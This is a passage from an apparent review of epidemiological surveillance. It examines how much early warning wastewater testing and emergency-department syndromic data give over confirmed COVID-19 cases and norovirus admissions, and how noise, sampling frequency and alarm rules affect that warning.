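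This check can't detect a change in testing, though. If infections follow a bell-shaped wave with a standard deviation of two weeks, and the share that tests find doubles every eight weeks, the peak in cases moves about 2.4 days later because later infections are more likely to be counted. The case curve keeps the same shape, so this delay looks exactly like lead. In early 2020, the supply of tests was growing in many places, which probably lengthened some of the published leads.

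### The most that biology and laboratories allow

Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021), in *Plausible lead time for wastewater based epidemiology as an early warning system for COVID-19*, approached the question from the other direction. They asked how large a lead is possible in a place where anyone with symptoms can get a test at once. Their estimate depends on three quantities, all in days:

- s, the time from first symptoms to the first virus in stool, from −2 (two days before symptoms) to 3
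- w, the time from shedding to a sewage result, from 1 to 3
- c, the time from first symptoms to a patient's test result, from 0 to 3

The sewage result arrives s + w days after symptoms start and the patient's result arrives c days after, so sewage leads confirmed cases by c − (s + w) days.

| | Best case for sewage | Middle of each range | Best case for patient tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First virus in stool (s) | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
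| Sewage result (w) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Patient's result (c) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lead of sewage | 4 days | −1 day | −6 days |

Bibby and colleagues give a range from a four-day lead for sewage to a six-day lead for patient tests. At the midpoint, patient tests lead by a day. The midpoint isn't necessarily the most likely value, but it shows that sewage doesn't automatically give an earlier signal than a good testing system.

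The range for w is realistic only for a fairly efficient programme. Sewage can take up to 35 hours to travel through the pipes, and an automatic sampler usually collects for 24 hours. The sample may then need shipping, and some laboratories wait for enough samples to fill a batch. Many studies leave out these delays by dating each result to the day of sampling, as the New Haven team did.

There is less evidence for s, the day shedding in stool starts relative to symptoms. Some of it comes from experiments in which researchers infected African green monkeys through the nose. Only two of the 12 monkeys in the comparison had virus in their stool before they developed a fever, 1.1 and 0.7 days earlier. None had virus in stool before it appeared in the nose. Among hospital patients in another study, the first positive stool samples came three days after the patients sought care. Olesen and colleagues,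 by contrast, put the start of shedding 1 to 6 days before symptoms. Setting s to −6 raises the largest possible lead from four days to eight, so much of the disagreement about how early sewage can give a signal comes from poor data on when shedding starts.

The bound may still be too high, because it counts from the first virus in stool. A city's readings depend on when people shed most of their virus, which is probably after symptoms begin. The bound may also be too low for infections that never cause symptoms, since people without symptoms don't seek a test and may never be diagnosed. Bibby and colleagues accept that longer leads are possible where such infections are common and patient testing misses them.

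The New Haven lead of 6 to 8 days over reported cases exceeds the four-day maximum but doesn't contradict it. Patients' results there took about six days to appear, twice the upper limit for c, and the sludge figures left out laboratory time.

### Early studies and the date problem

Other studies from the first year found leads of similar size. In Massachusetts, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 titers in wastewater foreshadow dynamics and clinical presentation*, found that trends appeared in sewage 4 to 10 days before they appeared in new cases. In Louisville, Kentucky, viral RNA in samples from five treatment centres rose about a week before reported weekly incidence in the winter of 2020–21, according to *The Rapid Assessment of Aggregated Wastewater Samples for Genomic Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*. A six-month study in Attica, the region around Athens, found sewage 5 days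 ahead of cases, 8 days ahead of hospital admissions and 9 days ahead of intensive care admissions, as summarised by Lippi, Henry and Mattiuzzi (2025) in *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*.

The lead tended to vanish when researchers dated cases by when the patient's specimen was collected. Researchers in Wisconsin found no lead when they did this. Weekly samples from the San Francisco Bay Area between April and September 2020 also showed no lead when both sewage and patients' tests were dated by when they were collected.

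The lead can be short even within a single building. At a school in upstate New York, staff collected 28 samples over the 2021–22 school year. *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* reports that the samples correlated best with cases one day later and not at all by the fourth day. Twenty-eight samples from one school are weak evidence, but the result is roughly consistent with the estimate by Bibby and colleagues.

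Some researchers still report much longer leads. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* (2026) reports the strongest association with reported cases at a lead of 10 days, and cites other studies with leads of 1 to 28 days. The 10-day figure needs caution because it comes from one of the two viral genes measured, and the other showed no statistically significant association at most lags. The researchers also compared sewage with a seven-day rolling average of cases, which adds about three days to the lead if each average covers that day and the six before it.

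Where patients are well tested, a lead of several weeks over confirmed cases is hard to reconcile with what is known about shedding. A lead that long is more plausible for a first detection in a place where few people take tests.

### Ottawa and Hamilton before and after vaccination

Evidence from two Canadian cities suggests that the lead can also change over time in one place. Researchers compared sewage in Ottawa and Hamilton, Ontario, with four clinical measures before and after mass vaccination. These are the leads that Lippi and colleagues report:

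| Sewage compared with | Before mass vaccination | After mass vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| New confirmed cases | 5–10 days | none |
| Hospital admissions | 10–14 days | 3–4 days |
| Intensive care admissions | 10–14 days | 2–14 days |
| Deaths | 19–20 days | 9–18 days |

Faster test reporting might explain why sewage lost its lead over cases, but it can't easily explain the lost lead over admissions, because seriously ill people go to hospital whether or not tests are easy to get. The lead fell by 5 to 10 days over cases and 7 to 10 days over admissions, so the gap between cases and admissions hardly changed. Either the sewage signal came later after infection than it had before, or illness came sooner.

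Vaccination is one possible cause, but new variants spread over the same period. A variant that makes people ill faster would bring both cases and admissions forward, but not the sewage signal. Data from two cities aren't enough to separate these explanations, and part of the change may come from imprecision in estimating the best shift. Either way, a health department that measured its lead in 2020 and planned around it would have been relying on warning time it no longer had.

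### American plants against hospital admissions, 2023–24

By 2023, far fewer Americans were taking tests that entered official counts, so Schenk and colleagues compared sewage with hospital admissions rather than confirmed cases. They used 29,364 samples collected from 189 plants between May 2023 and June 2024, with most plants sampling two or three times a week. For each of ten states where the plants covered a large share of the population, they estimated the lead both by cross-correlation and by averaging the gaps between the sewage and admissions peaks in two waves.

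| State | Lead by peak timing (days) | Lead by cross-correlation (days) |
|---|---|---|
| California | 12 | 3 |
| Massachusetts | 12 | 4 |
| Alaska | 11 | 9 |
| Utah | 9.5 | 5 |
| Hawaii | 7.5 | 10 |
| New Jersey | 7.5 | 4 |
| Florida | 6.5 | 5 |
| Nevada | 2 | 2 |
| Nebraska | −3.5 | −4 |
| Idaho | −7.5 | 3 |
| Median | 7.5 | 4 |

A negative number means that sewage trailed admissions, as it did in Nebraska by both methods and in Idaho by peak timing. The study's headline range of 2 to 12 days excludes these results. Each of the two states had only two or three plants in the study, covering about a sixth of the population, so the sewage may have come from different towns than the patients.

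The differences between the methods are as large as the lead itself. Their estimates differ by at least 3.5 days in five of the ten states, and by nine days in California. The lead also changed from one wave to the next, even with the same laboratory and method. Across all the states in the study, the median peak in sewage came nine days before the median peak in admissions in the late summer of 2023, but only four days before it in the winter wave that followed.

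These figures are for sewage's lead over hospital admissions. Its lead over confirmed cases should be shorter, because people usually take a test before they are ill enough for hospital. In Ottawa and Hamilton after mass vaccination, sewage led admissions by 3 to 4 days but did not lead cases. The American median lead over admissions, 4 days by cross-correlation, is similar, which suggests that sewage would have had little lead over cases if enough people had still been taking tests.

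### Sweden's evaluation

*Evaluation of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 surveillance for monitoring COVID-19 trends and early warning* (Ohlson, Rehn and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test of sewage as a routine early warning. It covered all 19 plants in Sweden's national network, which serve 43% of the population, and compared weekly sewage readings with weekly reported cases over 72 weeks, from July 2023 to December 2024. The team included staff of the Public Health Agency of Sweden, which runs the case reporting, and of the university that tests the sewage.

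Sewage and confirmed cases matched best with no shift at 11 plants, with sewage a week ahead at five, and with sewage a week behind at three. Over the whole period, the median correlation was barely higher with no shift (0.80) than with a shift of one week in either direction (0.79). During the seven weeks of autumn 2023 when cases were rising, no shift was best at 17 plants, and moving sewage a week ahead cut the median correlation from 0.84 to 0.57. Ohlson and colleagues treat the correlations as descriptions, not as proof that sewage can predict cases, because seven weekly points make a small sample and two rising series will correlate anyway.

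They also checked how often a rise in sewage readings matched a rise in cases in the same week. When they counted an increase of more than 10% from one week to the next as an alarm, the positive predictive value was 63%, so more than a third of the alarms had no matching rise in reported cases. With a 25% threshold, fewer than half of the alarms were right. Fitting a trend through three weeks of data raised the value at the 10% threshold to 74% in Stockholm and 68% nationally. Sewage readings were more reliable when they did not rise. With the 25% threshold, a three-week trend that showed no rise was right about 95% of the time in Stockholm and 90% nationally.

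These results compare sewage and cases in the same week. They generally got worse when the researchers used sewage to predict cases one, two or three weeks later. The researchers also left out the weeks with the lowest readings, where small changes produce large percentage changes, so a real programme that reacted to every week would probably do even worse.

Some of the false alarms may have reflected real increases in infection. Sweden tested mainly patients in health care and vulnerable residents of care homes, so the case count could miss a rise in the rest of the population. The limited testing also makes Sweden's lack of a consistent lead more surprising, because Bibby and colleagues expected sewage to gain an advantage where testing is scarce. Studies in Belgium, Italy and Scotland during the Omicron period found no consistent lead either, nor did Denmark, which tested extensively.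 A Norwegian study saw some potential for early warning, but short-term fluctuations made the signals hard to interpret.

### What weekly sampling can hide

Sewage in Sweden could still have run a few days ahead of cases, because the study could detect shifts only in whole weeks. At 18 of the 19 plants, staff took one 24-hour sample each Monday. The case count ran from Monday to Sunday, so its midpoint was Thursday. A "same week" comparison therefore pairs each sample with cases from about three days later, on average.

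The neighbouring options pair Monday's sample with cases ten days later or four days earlier. If the best match is the option nearest the true lead, any lead between about zero and six days would appear as no shift. Averaging the best options across the plants suggests a lead of three or four days, but the correlations over the full period differ too little between options for this to be more than a hint.

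The Uppsala plant provides a partial check because it collected sewage every day and mixed each week's samples together, which moves the midpoint to Thursday as well. Its correlations were consistent with those of the other plants, which is evidence against a lead of nearly a week. Ohlson and colleagues accept that a lead of a few days may have looked like none, and conclude only that sewage had no consistent advantage on a weekly scale. Settling the question would require sampling several times a week and comparing the results with daily case counts.

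### What would lengthen or shorten the lead

Sewage's lead over confirmed cases depends most on how quickly patients are tested. In the formula by Bibby and colleagues, each extra day a patient waits for a test or a result adds a day to the lead. A new pathogen for which laboratories have few tests could therefore bring back the week-long leads of 2020. Routine testing of people without symptoms would shorten the lead.

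The lead over confirmed cases also depends on the pathogen and the population. More infections without symptoms would lengthen it. A variant that makes people ill sooner after infection would shorten it, unless shedding also starts sooner. Immunity could lengthen or shorten it, because it can change both how long people shed virus and how many of them fall ill.

Of the factors that affect sewage's lead over confirmed cases, health agencies have the most control over their own sampling. If the sewage signal runs six days ahead of reported cases, daily samples with results within a day leave 4.5 days of warning, after an average wait of half a day for the next sample and a day for the laboratory. Weekly samples with two days of laboratory work leave only half a day, because the average wait for the next sample is 3.5 days. If the epidemic doubles every three days, acting 4.5 days earlier means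 facing an epidemic about 65% smaller, while acting half a day earlier means facing one only about 11% smaller. If officials also wait seven days for a second weekly sample to confirm the rise, they will see the confirmed cases first.

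## How much of the sewage signal is noise?

Officials wait for a second sample because a single sewage reading can be very inaccurate. How long they need to wait depends on how widely readings scatter when infections are steady. Nobody can measure this scatter directly, because infections are rarely steady and their true number is unknown.

### Scatter and the size of the town

The 29,364 American samples that Schenk and colleagues compared with hospital admissions also show the scatter well, because one laboratory processed them all. Most readings are modest, but a few are enormous. Their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve, a pattern called log-normal. You would expect this if errors multiply, for example when rain halves a reading and the laboratory then recovers only a third of the virus. However, the logarithms fail formal tests for a bell curve and include too many very low values.

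The spread is wider at smaller plants. In the smallest fifth of plants, serving 5,000 to 30,000 people, the standard deviation was 0.57 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. It fell with each larger fifth, to 0.46 in the largest, which served more than 227,000 people. A reading one standard deviation from the average differs from it by a factor of 3.7 at the smallest plants and 2.9 at the largest.

These figures overstate the noise because they include two real waves of COVID-19. If small and large towns went through the same waves, subtracting the variance of the largest plants from that of the smallest roughly corrects for this. It leaves an extra standard deviation of about 0.34, or a factor of 2.2, due to small size. This is a lower limit on the noise at small plants, because the largest plants have some noise too. But if small towns had sharper epidemics, or differed more from one another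 in their average readings, part of the extra spread is real.

One heavy shedder distorts the reading less in a large city than in a small town. If one person in 1,000 is infected, 1,000 people are shedding virus in a city of a million and 10 in a town of 10,000. If they shed independently, the relative spread of their total shrinks with the square root of their number, so it should be ten times smaller in the city. The measured spread shrinks much less than that, so most of the spread at large plants probably comes from real waves, lasting differences between plants and laboratory error.

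Within a single city, too, readings vary more where the sewers serve fewer people. *Online trend estimation and detection of trend deviations in sub-sewershed time series* compared Houston's largest plant with pumping stations further up the same sewer network over 93 weeks. The standard deviation was 0.50 at the plant, which serves about 551,000 people, and 0.70 to 0.74 at three stations serving fewer than 5,000 each. At the smallest station, which serves 1,724 people, the highest reading was more than 20,000 times the lowest.

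### How long does a rise take to stand out?

Suppose infections double every week and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural-log units. About two-thirds of readings would fall between 61% and 165% of the true value. A standard deviation of 0.5 is optimistic for a small town, where the rough correction above gives at least 0.78.

On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and its slope is the growth rate. Here the slope is 0.69 per week, or 0.099 per day. An analyst who fits a line through the readings gets an estimate of the slope with a standard error of

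SE = σ / √[Σ(t − t̄)²]

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, t is the day of each sample and t̄ is the average of those days. Three weekly samples lie 7, 0 and 7 days from their average, so the sum of squares is 98 and the standard error is 0.5/9.9, or 0.051. The true slope of 0.099 is about two standard errors from zero.

| Sampling | Days from first to last sample | Slope, in standard errors from zero | Growth of the epidemic meanwhile |
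|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weekly samples | 14 | 2.0 | 4-fold |
| 4 weekly samples | 21 | 3.1 | 8-fold |
| 7 daily samples | 6 | 1.0 | 1.8-fold |
| 14 daily samples | 13 | 3.0 | 3.6-fold |

The common threshold of two standard errors is weak for an alarm. If infections are flat and an analyst repeats the test every week, chance alone produces a slope that steep in about 2.3% of weeks, or roughly once a year at each plant. A network of 20 plants would have a false alarm every two or three weeks. The rule also misses real growth half the time when the true slope is exactly two standard errors above zero. Requiring three standard errors cuts false alarms to about one per plant every 14 years, but takes another week of weekly sampling.

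With daily sampling, the slope reaches two standard errors ten days after the first sample, compared with 14 days for weekly sampling. The real gain is probably smaller, because errors on neighbouring days are not independent. For example, a person who sheds heavily for two weeks raises every reading in that time.

Faster epidemics can be detected sooner: if infections double every three days, six or seven daily samples are enough to detect growth at two standard errors. But the epidemic grows at least threefold in that time, about as much as the slower epidemic grows in its ten days of sampling.

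Waiting for certainty can therefore use up a lead of a few days, but case counts require waiting too. If a town reports 14 cases a day, chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of about 0.27 on the same logarithmic scale. The same calculation then needs about seven days of counts to reach two standard errors, or longer if few people are tested at weekends. Sewage sampled daily takes about four days longer, which cancels a four-day lead over cases. In a town that reports only two cases a day, the counts need about two weeks, so sewage keeps its whole lead and gains a few days.

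### How alarm rules have performed

Most programmes use simpler rules than a fitted line. The simplest, percent change, raises an alarm when the latest reading exceeds an earlier one by some margin. With the scatter assumed above and flat infections, a weekly reading is more than 10% higher than the previous week's about 45% of the time, and at least double it one time in six. More than a third of the alarms under the Swedish network's 10% rule had no matching rise in cases, which is about as good a result as could be expected.

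Percent change was also misleading in North Carolina, where researchers studied 1,783 samples from 19 plants between January 2021 and March 2022, a period that included the Delta and Omicron surges. In Laurinburg, readings rose more in the month before the Delta surge (103%) than in the ten days before it (17%), because of a single high sample. In Raleigh, the first reading of the surge was only 19% above the previous one, but it was the highest in more than seven weeks, which percent change doesn't take into account. Large percentages are especially misleading near the detection limit, where a reading can rise three- to sixfold and still be very low.

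The researchers therefore used a rule that combined percent change with the level of the reading and whether the virus had been detectable over the past month. They tested it on 38 surges, two at each plant.

| Result of the combined rule | Surges |
|---|---|
| Alarm within a day of the surge's start | 24 |
| Alarm 4 to 28 days early, before a larger rise | 8 |
| Alarm 35 or 46 days early, from one high sample | 2 |
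| Alarm late, by 4 to 25 days | 4 |

The researchers count the first two rows as successes, which gives 32 of 38, or 84%. They call this a predictive value, but it is closer to sensitivity, because it is a share of surges, not of alarms. It is also too favorable, because the researchers adjusted the rule on the same data they used to judge it, defined the start of each surge from the sewage curve, and counted only the first alarm after each variant had reached the state. Somebody using the rule in real time would not know when to start looking, and the test doesn't show how many false alarms would come in quiet months.

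The rule required a baseline of four samples to reduce false alarms, but this could also delay real ones. At the three plants where it missed the start of Omicron, the alarms came 14 to 25 days late. At two of them, the surge began within four days of the variant's arrival in the state, before the baseline was complete. Sewage readings took only 18 days on average to climb from the start of the surge to its peak, so the three alarms came close to the peak or after it.

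The sewage signal in North Carolina led cases by four to five days on average, with cases dated by first symptoms or specimen date, whichever was earlier. Around the two surges, the lead was only one or two days. Without the seven-day smoothing of case counts, the lead over the whole period was two to three days. Most of these plants sampled twice a week, so waiting for even one more sample to confirm a rise would have used up that lead.

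Colman and Kao, in *The impact of signal variability on epidemic growth rate estimation*, tried a more formal approach on 121 Scottish sites. They assume that the epidemic grows or shrinks exponentially, with occasional changes in the rate. Each time a new reading arrives, their program adds another change only if doing so raises the log-likelihood by more than a set threshold. A threshold of 8 means the readings must be about 3,000 times as probable with the change as without it.

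With a low threshold, the program detected waves earlier but also reported many "rises" that soon reversed. The number of waves it detected depended heavily on the exact setting when the threshold was below 6, and was fairly stable from 8 upwards. Colman and Kao recommend a threshold of 6 to 8, a range that reflects a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable as much as a statistical result.

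They then applied the same method to COVID-19 hospital admissions around the ten largest plants. On average across the sites, the estimated growth rates matched best when sewage ran two days ahead, and sewage led at six of the ten. This figure is more useful than most published leads because it already allows for both waiting times. On each day the program used only the data up to that day, and it applied the same standard of evidence to both series. The two-day lead doesn't allow for laboratory time, which could take up most of it.

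Control charts come from factories, where engineers use them to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up how far each reading lies above normal:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the latest reading in standard deviations above normal, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S reaches a limit h. If k is 0.5 and h is 4, four readings in a row at 1.5 standard deviations above normal set off the alarm, although one such reading alone would not.

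An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks a running average that gives the newest reading a fixed weight, such as 20%, and older readings progressively less. Ensor and colleagues use one in Houston to detect when readings at a pumping station depart from the trend at the large treatment plant downstream. They first estimate that trend with a model that separates it from measurement error. The estimates available at the time are much noisier than those made in hindsight and have wider margins of error.

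*Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* (Ocagli, Zambito and colleagues, 2025) applied CUSUM charts to samples from ten treatment plants. Between October 2021 and February 2022, five sewage peaks came 4 to 6 days before peaks in cases, 5.2 days on average. In a second period, up to August 2022, seven pairs of peaks were 6 days apart on average. Ocagli and colleagues conclude that the method gives reliable early warning.

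The dates of the peaks give reason to doubt the lead. In the first period, all five sewage peaks fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday, presumably sampling days, and all five case peaks fell on a Monday. Every gap in the list is either six days, the time from a Tuesday to the following Monday, or four, the time from a Thursday. In the second period, every case peak fell on a Tuesday or Wednesday, and four of the seven gaps were exactly a week. If case counts have a weekly rhythm, the calendar alone could produce such gaps. The lead also depends on which peaks are paired. The highest sewage reading of the first period came on 4 January 2022 and the highest case count on 17 January, and pairing these would give a lead of 13 days.

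The Veneto study lists only matched peaks, so it gives no count of false alarms or missed rises. Its comparison with hospital admissions comes closest to such a count, with matches for four of the five sewage peaks in the first period.

### Drift in the ratio of cases to sewage

Averaging over a long enough period removes scatter but not drift, which is a slow change in how much signal one infection produces. Both sewage and case counts can drift, and it is usually hard to tell which has changed.

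Varkila, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US*, tested how well sewage readings identified county-weeks with at least 200 new cases per 100,000 people, using data from 268 counties from January to September 2022. Their main sewage measure was a percentile that ranks the current reading between the lowest and highest that the plant has recorded. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen high-case county-week has a higher percentile than a randomly chosen other one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

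In the first quarter, the AUC was 0.95 for cases and 0.86 for hospital admissions two weeks later. It fell to 0.84 in the second quarter and 0.72 in the third, figures that the paper gives for cases and admissions together. A cut-off at the 51st percentile caught 82% of the high-case weeks in the first quarter and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. In later quarters, the same cut-off would have been less and less informative about the official counts.

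Varkila and colleagues attribute the change mostly to home testing. In surveys, the share of people with symptoms who used a home test rose from 5% in late 2021 to 20% that winter. Judging by manufacturers' data, users reported only about 3% of results to health authorities. The weaker link with admissions must have other causes, which may include immunity, milder variants and less routine testing of patients on arrival. On this account, official counts missed more infections, while sewage remained a fair guide to them.

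They also tested the percent change over 15 days, which scored between 0.50 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. But this is weak evidence of how well percent change detects growth, because they tested whether a rising signal goes with a high number of cases. A county can have many cases while infections fall, or few while they rise.

*Statistical Relationship Between Wastewater Data and Case Notifications for COVID-19 Surveillance* (Haraguchi, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) covers 107 counties from July 2020 to March 2023. Its model predicts each county's weekly cases from the county's sewage reading and a term that can change every week but is the same for all counties. That term measures drift in the number of reported cases that correspond to a given sewage reading. It was high during the winter wave of 2020–21, the Delta wave and the first Omicron wave, and it declined steadily after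 early 2022.

The long decline fits the spread of home testing, but the peaks during waves are harder to interpret. At the median slope of 0.55, doubling the sewage signal goes with only about 1.5 times as many reported cases. Measurement noise flattens a fitted slope in this way. If cases are really proportional to the sewage signal and the fitted slope is too shallow, the weekly term has to account for the rest of the rise in cases whenever sewage rises everywhere at once. It would then peak in every wave even if testing and shedding had not changed.

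The median correlation between this model's predicted cases and the observed cases is 0.90 across 107 counties, with 23 counties below 0.8. But the model learned its weekly term from the case counts themselves, so someone using sewage because case counts had become unreliable could not fit the term this way.

The ratio of reported cases to sewage signal can drift a lot. In *Expansion of wastewater-based disease surveillance to improve health equity*, Kadonsky, Naughton and colleagues (2023) measured it in three communities in California's Central Valley. It averaged 4.7 in the first Omicron wave and 0.8 in the wave that followed later in 2022, nearly a sixfold fall. The ratio of hospital patients to sewage signal moved much less, from 0.5 to 0.3, and the margins of error overlap. This suggests that the fall in the case ratio came more from missing tests than from a change in shedding. Two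 of the communities switched laboratories between the waves, but the third, Davis, used the same one and its ratio fell too.

A sixfold change matters a great deal when converting sewage readings into an expected number of reported cases, but much less when spotting fast growth. Spread over about six months, it amounts to 1% a day, while an epidemic that doubles weekly grows by 10% a day. Infections that doubled every ten weeks would also grow by about 1% a day, so drift of this size would have hidden such a slow wave from the case counts completely.

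In *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) tested 345 samples collected between July 2020 and November 2025 from the main treatment plant in Montpellier, France, which serves about 450,000 people. The correlation between the sewage signal and the number of positive tests averaged 0.75 within single waves but was only 0.41 over the whole pandemic period, as would be expected if the ratio between the two shifts from one wave to the next. During the first Omicron wave, for example, positive tests were high compared with the sewage signal, which Liabeuf and colleagues put down to people shedding less virus.

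Liabeuf and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how the two series diverged completely in July 2025. In their discussion, they describe a high, brief peak in sewage with no corresponding rise in cases. In their results section, they describe a high peak in positive tests in late July with no rise in sewage.

If the sewage peak was real, Liabeuf and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a burst of infections that testing missed. France's national database of test results had closed two years earlier, leaving only tests from Montpellier's hospital, and many people were away or visiting for the summer holidays. Infected people may instead have shed more virus, but a new variant that caused this should have raised readings for longer than a week or two. The peak could also be noise. By then the plant took only one sample a week, so a brief peak may rest on a single sample.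 Few people were infected, and 11 samples between March 2024 and November 2025 contained no detectable virus, so a few heavy shedders could have had an unusually large effect.

If the peak was in the tests instead, the hospital may have tested more people, or an outbreak among its patients may have barely touched the city. In their results section, Liabeuf and colleagues suggest that the amount of virus people excrete varies. A second sewage sample in the same week would have helped to identify a measurement error, but it would not have shown whether the hospital's tests represented the city.

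## How far ahead do emergency visits, helpline calls, surveys and web searches run?

Syndromic surveillance counts what people do when they feel ill, so it doesn't depend on how much virus they shed. A hospital computer can also send a record within hours, while a sewage sample has to go through a laboratory. Its weakness is that people's behavior changes.

### From a visit to an alarm

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, staff record the main reason for the visit, called the chief complaint, as a short phrase or code. A doctor may add a provisional diagnosis before any test results come back. Surveillance software sorts these entries into syndromes, which are groups of related symptoms or diagnoses such as "influenza-like illness" or "gastroenteritis". Each day it counts the entries in each syndrome and flags counts that are unusually high compared with the baseline, the number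 expected for the time of year.

In the United States, the National Syndromic Surveillance Program collects emergency department records. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, hospitals send records without names to state and local health departments or regional data exchanges, which pass them on to a shared national platform. The program receives data from 85% of US emergency departments, and a visit is available for analysis within 24 hours. CDC's *PHDS Progress Highlights* lists 38 states in which at least 90% of emergency departments take part, so the gaps lie mostly in the other 12. CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* sets a national target of 86%, which suggests that the agency expects little further growth.

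The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) runs separate syndromic surveillance systems for different kinds of care in England. The figures below come from three of its bulletins: *Emergency department syndromic surveillance system bulletin (England) 2026 week 1* (2026), *GP in hours syndromic surveillance system (England) bulletin* (2024) and *Remote Health Advice Syndromic Surveillance System Bulletin (England) 2025 Week 48* (2025).

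| System | What it counts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | Main diagnosis, usually without a laboratory test | 133 departments, January 2026 |
| Family doctors | Consultations for selected conditions | 1,842 practices with 19 million patients, May 2024 |
| NHS 111, the national health helpline and website | Symptoms that people report | About 411,000 calls and 182,000 online assessments in one week of November 2025 |

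England's national series of emergency visits includes a department only if it sent data on each of the past seven days, within two days of the patients' arrival. When a department qualifies, the series includes all its past data, so the plotted history can change from week to week. In the first week of 2026, only about 58% of attendances had a diagnosis code the system could use.

According to UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance* (2026), public summaries come out every Thursday afternoon. A doctor who relies on them learns about Monday's patients ten days later, while the agency's own staff can see the rise within two or three days.

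### What sorting and baselines do to the signal

Sorting patients by symptoms misses many and includes others by mistake. *Syndromic Surveillance*, a review of published experience (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026), cites an early American test in which sorting by diagnosis codes had a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 97%. Suppose 1,000 patients come in each day and 100 have the illness of interest. The system counts 44 of them plus 27 of the other 900, for a total of 71. If the number with the illness doubles and nothing else changes, the count rises to 115, an increase of only 62%.

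The distortion is worse at the start of an epidemic. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have the illness, the system counts about 34, and if 20 do, it counts about 38. Chance alone moves a daily count of that size by about six. Choosing better codes would help, but few studies justify the codes they use (Rose, Craig and Muscatello, 2026, *Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Diagnostic Code Selection*).

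Comparing counts with a baseline can cause false alarms too. During the 2002 Winter Olympics in Utah, officials compared patient numbers with those of earlier periods and treated any count above the 95% confidence interval as a concern. Even with a correct baseline, a count lands above that interval by chance about 2.5% of the time. The English emergency bulletin covers 14 indicators in nine regions, or 126 series. An agency that applied the Utah rule to all 126 every day would get about three false alarms a day.

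A baseline also assumes that people with the same illness seek care as often as they used to. UKHSA builds its emergency baselines from data since April 2018, excluding the pandemic period. In December 2023, it had to refit its baseline for influenza-like illness because people sought care differently after COVID-19. Attendances for COVID-19-like illness have no baseline, so analysts can judge only whether they are rising.

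Weekends, public holidays and software faults can add more noise. In the last week of November 2025, NHS 111 handled 56% more calls on Saturday than on Wednesday, when family doctors' surgeries are open. UKHSA corrects for weekends and public holidays with an adjusted seven-day average, which takes some days to show a change. In the same week, it was investigating a possible coding fault in online assessments from the South East that had affected national trends for vomiting and respiratory infections.

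For these reasons, UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance* advises against using the data to estimate the number of cases or to compare levels between areas. Contacts can also be high without rising. UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance summary* (2026) reports that, in the last week of August, contacts for stomach and bowel illness were stable or falling but still above baseline in several systems.

### How early and how reliable are clinical records?

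Getsova and Rangelova found that many studies report a lead of 2 to 14 days over standard laboratory reporting. As with sewage, part of that lead arises because laboratory results are reported slowly. In *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections*, German researchers compared emergency records of gut infections from 2019 to 2023 with laboratory reports. The two matched best when the emergency records ran one week ahead, which the researchers attribute to delays in laboratory reporting.

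The lead time depends as much on the illness as on the reporting system. *AI-Enabled Diagnostic Prediction within Electronic Health Records to Enhance Biosurveillance* describes software that predicts diagnoses from patients' records and looks for clusters. Its average lead ranged from 2.5 days for shigellosis, a fast-acting bacterial gut infection, to more than three weeks for syphilis, and roughly tracked each disease's incubation period. For unspecified illness, the category closest to an unknown new disease, the lead was one day for gut symptoms and 1.5 days for respiratory symptoms. These averages overstate the typical warning because they include only outbreaks for which the software had a positive lead. It had no positive lead for mumps or rubella.

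The same software produced 12 false positives in nine years, far fewer than a simple threshold would have. This low false-alarm rate is encouraging, but it is less useful if the system misses outbreaks or detects them late.

Getsova and Rangelova put the sensitivity of emergency data at 47% and the specificity at 92%. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 town-weeks with 50 real rises, a detector with those rates would give about 24 true alarms and 76 false ones. This is only a rough guide, because Getsova and Rangelova combined studies that measured different things and did not weight them by size or quality. They call the two figures illustrative.

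Evaluations also lack a definite epidemic start date to compare an alarm with. *Evaluation of the Automated and Early Detection of Seasonal Epidemic Onset* tested a new alarm method on data from 21 European countries and notes that there is no gold standard for when a seasonal epidemic begins. The researchers therefore compared the new method's alarms with those of an established method and checked whether illness kept rising after the earlier alarm. Continued growth means the earlier alarm was probably real, but it doesn't show how long the epidemic had already been growing.

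### Norovirus in British Columbia

Norovirus, a common cause of vomiting and diarrhoea, allows a direct comparison between sewage and emergency visits. Both are useful for tracking it because ordinary case counts miss nearly all cases. In a Canadian survey from 2014–15, 14.5% of people with acute stomach illness sought medical care, and doctors ordered tests for 12.5% of those, so fewer than 2% were tested.

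*Wastewater surveillance as an early warning indicator for norovirus* (Irwin, Prystajecky and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly averages from 6,167 sewage samples with 1,252 hospital admissions involving norovirus and 237,365 emergency visits for diarrhoea, nausea or vomiting. The samples came from 12 treatment plants in British Columbia between January 2021 and September 2025.

| Sewage compared with | Best shift | Correlation at that shift |
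|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | Sewage two weeks ahead | 0.71 |
| Emergency visits, raw sewage readings | No shift | 0.83 |
| Emergency visits, readings adjusted for flow | Sewage one week behind | 0.76 |

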